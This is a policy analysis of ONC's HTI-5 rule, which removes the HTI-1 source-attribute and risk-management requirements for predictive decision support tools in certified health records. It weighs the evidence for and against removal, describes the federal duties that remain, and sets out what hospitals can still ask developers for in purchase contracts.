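Some information was certainly missing before the rule. Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, merged 15 sets of reporting guidelines into 220 items and looked for them in the documentation of 12 widely used Epic models. The median document covered 39% of the items, and the most complete one covered 47%. The documents usually reported basics such as what the model predicts, its intended use and its AUC, but often did not report external validation or results by race or sex.

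The 39% figure overstates the problem, because 77 of the 220 items appeared in only one guideline, and few hospitals would need all of those. The gaps in external validation and fairness are more serious. HTI-1 requires developers to address both, but it lets them state that external results are not available. The rule could therefore show a hospital that nobody had tested a model elsewhere, without leading anyone to test it.

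*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analyzed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. Of these, 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those used models from their health record developer, the kind HTI-1 later covered. Among hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins and hospitals in larger systems were more likely to test.

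A hospital that can't test a model depends heavily on what the developer tells it, so the attributes should matter most to poorer, independent hospitals. But those hospitals may also have nobody on staff who can interpret an AUC.

Neither study measures the effect of the attributes, since both used data from before 2025. ONC wrote in the HTI-5 proposal that it had seen no published research showing that the attributes improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI. Nobody appears to have tested the original prediction.

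### ONC's case for removal

Besides saying that evidence was lacking, ONC concluded that it had been wrong to assume the attributes would help organizations and professionals decide whether to use a tool, and that the predicted benefits "are not being realized".

ONC's main argument was that the attributes did not appear to be used. Developers had told it that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to engage with them while caring for patients. ONC said that, although users had had access since the start of 2025, it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed even one attribute. It also had no public evidence that the attributes had improved care, for example by leading a hospital to remove a deficient algorithm or test an algorithm on local data.

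The EHR Association made the claim about clinicians in a letter of 16 April 2025 that suggested requirements for ONC to cut. The association's members were well placed to know how customers used their software, but they also paid to comply with the rule. The association wrote less than four months after the deadline, when many hospitals had probably not yet decided who should have access to the attributes.

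ONC took its argument about unequal treatment from the same letter. Certified developers had to document their models and manage the risks, while many other companies selling similar tools to hospitals did not have to. The association called this "simply unacceptable". ONC acknowledged the inconsistency and said limits on its legal powers kept it from treating similar technologies alike.

This complaint is fair, and it is probably the most important one for a company competing with an unregulated startup. But it supports equal rules, which could mean requiring documentation from every developer or from none. ONC tried to cover more outside tools in its 2023 proposal but backed off when developers objected. Removing the attributes makes competition more equal by leaving hospitals with less guaranteed information about the tools most of them use.

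Developers also told ONC that the requirements were burdensome and held back innovation. The proposal did not support this argument with a figure for the cost of the attributes alone or an example of a product that a developer had delayed or abandoned because of them.

ONC's remaining reason was political. It said that removing the attributes would comply with Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed on 23 January 2025. That order told agencies to review actions taken under Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI, and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. HTI-1 had cited Biden's order, which Trump revoked on 20 January 2025.

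The attributes are only loosely connected to President Biden's executive order. ONC pointed out that it had proposed them more than six months before he signed the order, so they can't have originated there, though it argued that its aims were much the same as the order's. That similarity explains why a new administration would want to review the rule, but it isn't evidence about whether hospitals found the attributes useful.

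### Does a year of silence mean that nobody used them?

There has been no public sign that hospitals used the attributes heavily, which is some evidence that they didn't. Heavy use would probably have produced one within a year, such as a hospital describing at a conference how it rejected a model after reading about the training data, or a developer boasting that customers valued its documentation.

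It is weak evidence, though, because most use would leave no public trace. A purchasing committee that rejects a sepsis model after reading that it has no external validation has no reason to publish the decision and may not want to annoy the supplier. The criterion also did not require hospitals to report how often anyone opened an attribute.

ONC had better evidence for some of its other proposals. It cited developers' own test results for 2024, including 66 million medications that Epic's customers had reconciled, to show that clinicians used a function for reconciling medication lists. Results from 2024 could not cover the source attributes, which developers only had to supply from January 2025. ONC could have waited for later data or asked a few large developers how often users opened the attributes, and a count near zero would have been far more persuasive than the absence of public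 reports.

Effects on care would take even longer to appear. A hospital would need to compare models, replace one, and collect enough sepsis cases to see a difference, and researchers would then have to publish the results. ONC had made a ten-year forecast and declared it was failing within the first year. ONC may well be right about the attributes, since the forecast looked optimistic from the start, but it could not have known this from a lack of published studies.

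ONC concluded that the attributes had not helped organizations decide whether to install a tool, but the testimony it cited was about clinicians during care, a different group with much less time to read them.

### The case for keeping the attributes

Many of the rule's defenders focused on hospital governance, procurement and safety teams. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the attributes, and some argued that these teams are the real readers. On this view, it matters little if nurses never open the attributes. A hospital's AI committee could ask for them before a tool went live and later compare the developer's promises with the tool's results.

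The California Department of Justice (2026) made the most detailed argument in a letter to HHS on 27 February, the last day for comments. The state's attorney general had been asking hospitals since August 2022 how they deal with racial and ethnic bias in commercial algorithms. Many hospitals said they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors had built their models, and said vendors often withheld important details as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether the result was still biased.

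The letter also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies. In March 2025 the coalition collected more than 150 responses from its members, about 90% of whom rated transparency as important. The coalition also introduced its own model card in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente.

This is decent evidence that hospitals want to know more about the models they buy, but not that they used the source attributes. The state's inquiry began more than two years before the requirement applied, and the letter doesn't separate what hospitals said before that date from what they said after it. Members of a coalition for responsible AI are also more likely than most to call transparency important, and people often say they value information they never read.

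The coalition's model card can be used to argue for or against the requirement. It suggests that health systems wanted something like the attributes badly enough to try a voluntary version. ONC could argue that they therefore don't need a federal rule. But Kaiser Permanente can get answers from a supplier much more easily than a 25-bed rural hospital can.

California also disputed the reasoning about executive orders, citing federal court decisions to argue that an agency must justify a change in regulation even when a president directs it. It said ONC should revise the attributes if some hospitals found them hard to use. The state had a point, because several of the attributes' weaknesses, such as the lack of common performance measures, came from ONC's own choices. ONC proposed removing the requirement without considering in detail whether more people would have read a shorter list with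 more comparable entries.

### What the final rule removes and keeps

ONC released HTI-5 on 26 October 2026, two days before its formal publication. Pennic reports that the rule removes three paragraphs of the decision support criterion. Paragraph (iv) lists the attributes, (v) requires software to let users see and edit them, and (vi) sets the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The rule also ends the separate duty to keep the attributes and risk practices under review. According to Nonalgorithmic, the attributes and the risk management duty end on 28 December 2026.

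The removal also appears to cover the 13 attributes for evidence-based DSIs. Press accounts mention only the predictive ones, but paragraph (iv) contains both lists, and ONC proposed to remove all source-attribute requirements. If so, certified software will no longer have to show which guideline an alert is based on or who funded the work, a requirement that has existed in some form since ONC's 2012 rule.

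The decision support criterion itself remains, so software must still let users activate both evidence-based and predictive tools. The proposal would also have narrowed this requirement, because HTI-1 required software to support predictive tools that used any item in a standard federal data set, including phone numbers. Developers had complained about the cost of supporting inputs that hardly any model would need.

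Across the whole program, ONC proposed to remove 34 criteria but removed 14 and revised seven. The largest retreat was on privacy and security, where it had planned to drop all 13 criteria but kept them after most commenters objected. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investor's newsletter, reports that providers feared they would have to check for these functions themselves. Small and rural providers worried most, because they have the least power to get these functions written into a contract.

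Most commenters also objected to removing the attributes, but ONC did not change its position on this point. It acknowledged that transparency has value but, according to Gayed, replied that it had not seen benefits that justified the cost and that the requirements applied to a relatively limited group of developers. Nonalgorithmic adds that ONC considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

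Gayed defends the different treatment by arguing that buyers can't easily verify security, whereas how a company explains its AI is a design choice that the market can handle. This is true of a screen's layout but less true of the information on it. A hospital can't tell from using a model which patients were in its training data, just as it can't see how well the software encrypts a record. A small hospital is also no better placed to negotiate over disclosure of training data than over encryption.

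HHS expects HTI-5 to save $108.1 million a year indefinitely, starting in 2027. At a 7% discount rate, those savings are worth about $1.55 billion today ($108.1 million divided by 0.07, with some rounding). The estimate covers all the changes in the rule, and removing the attributes is only one of them.

The savings from the whole rule come to roughly $1.1 billion over ten years, before discounting. ONC once predicted $3 billion in benefits from better sepsis models, and even half of that would exceed the savings. The two figures measure different things and are not precise enough to subtract, but the comparison shows how much depends on ONC's judgment that the benefits never arrived. If ONC is right, dropping the attributes saves developers money with little harm to patients, but if the original forecast was even half right, the removal is not worth the savings.

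The EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations. Its statement did not mention the attributes.

### The federal duties that remain

Two sets of federal rules still apply to some of the same tools, though neither gives hospitals a comparable list of information.

The FDA regulates the manufacturers of software that counts as a medical device, such as many programs that analyze scans. But Nonalgorithmic notes that many of the decision support tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's device review. Administrative software that only fills appointment slots, for example, would not normally be a medical device, although HTI-1 could cover it. The California Department of Justice described one such tool at the University of California, San Francisco. It predicted which patients would miss appointments so that staff could double-book their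 slots. Staff double-booked poorer and marginalized patients more often.

Some developers may keep part of their documentation anyway, because certain decision support software is exempt from medical device regulation only if health care professionals can review the basis for its recommendations.

The other set of rules comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. Under a 2024 HHS regulation, hospitals and other covered organizations must make reasonable efforts to identify patient care tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

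This duty falls mainly on the hospital, which often doesn't know a model's inputs. The source attributes helped because developers had to say whether a tool used race, sex, date of birth or disability. After 28 December, the hospital will still have this duty under Section 1557, but no certification rule will require developers to disclose those inputs. The regulation covers only discrimination, so it doesn't help a hospital find out whether a sepsis alert is inaccurate for all patients.

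### What hospitals can ask for

HTI-5 does not forbid developers from keeping the attributes, and some may leave the existing fields in place. Hospitals can copy the current entries before the requirement ends to keep a record of what their supplier said about each model.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to require them again with every model update, because an update can make the earlier figures obsolete, as happened with Epic's sepsis model.

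A contract can also fill gaps in the rule. For a sepsis alert, a hospital could name the performance measures it wants, including accuracy before a doctor suspects infection, and ask for the alert rate, the date of the last update, and notice before the next one. It should also keep the right to test the model and discuss the results with other hospitals.

Hospitals will also have to monitor predictive tools, since the program will no longer require certified developers to manage their tools' risks. Nonalgorithmic recommends recording which alerts staff override, which outputs they reverse and how long each review takes. Its example is a Medicare pilot that uses AI to decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after people reviewed them. Only a record of both decisions could show that the reviewers approved 22 of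 every 38 requests that the AI did not.

Large health systems can probably get most of these terms, but a small hospital that accepts a developer's standard contract may get none. Such a hospital is also the least likely to have staff who can test a model on its own patients.
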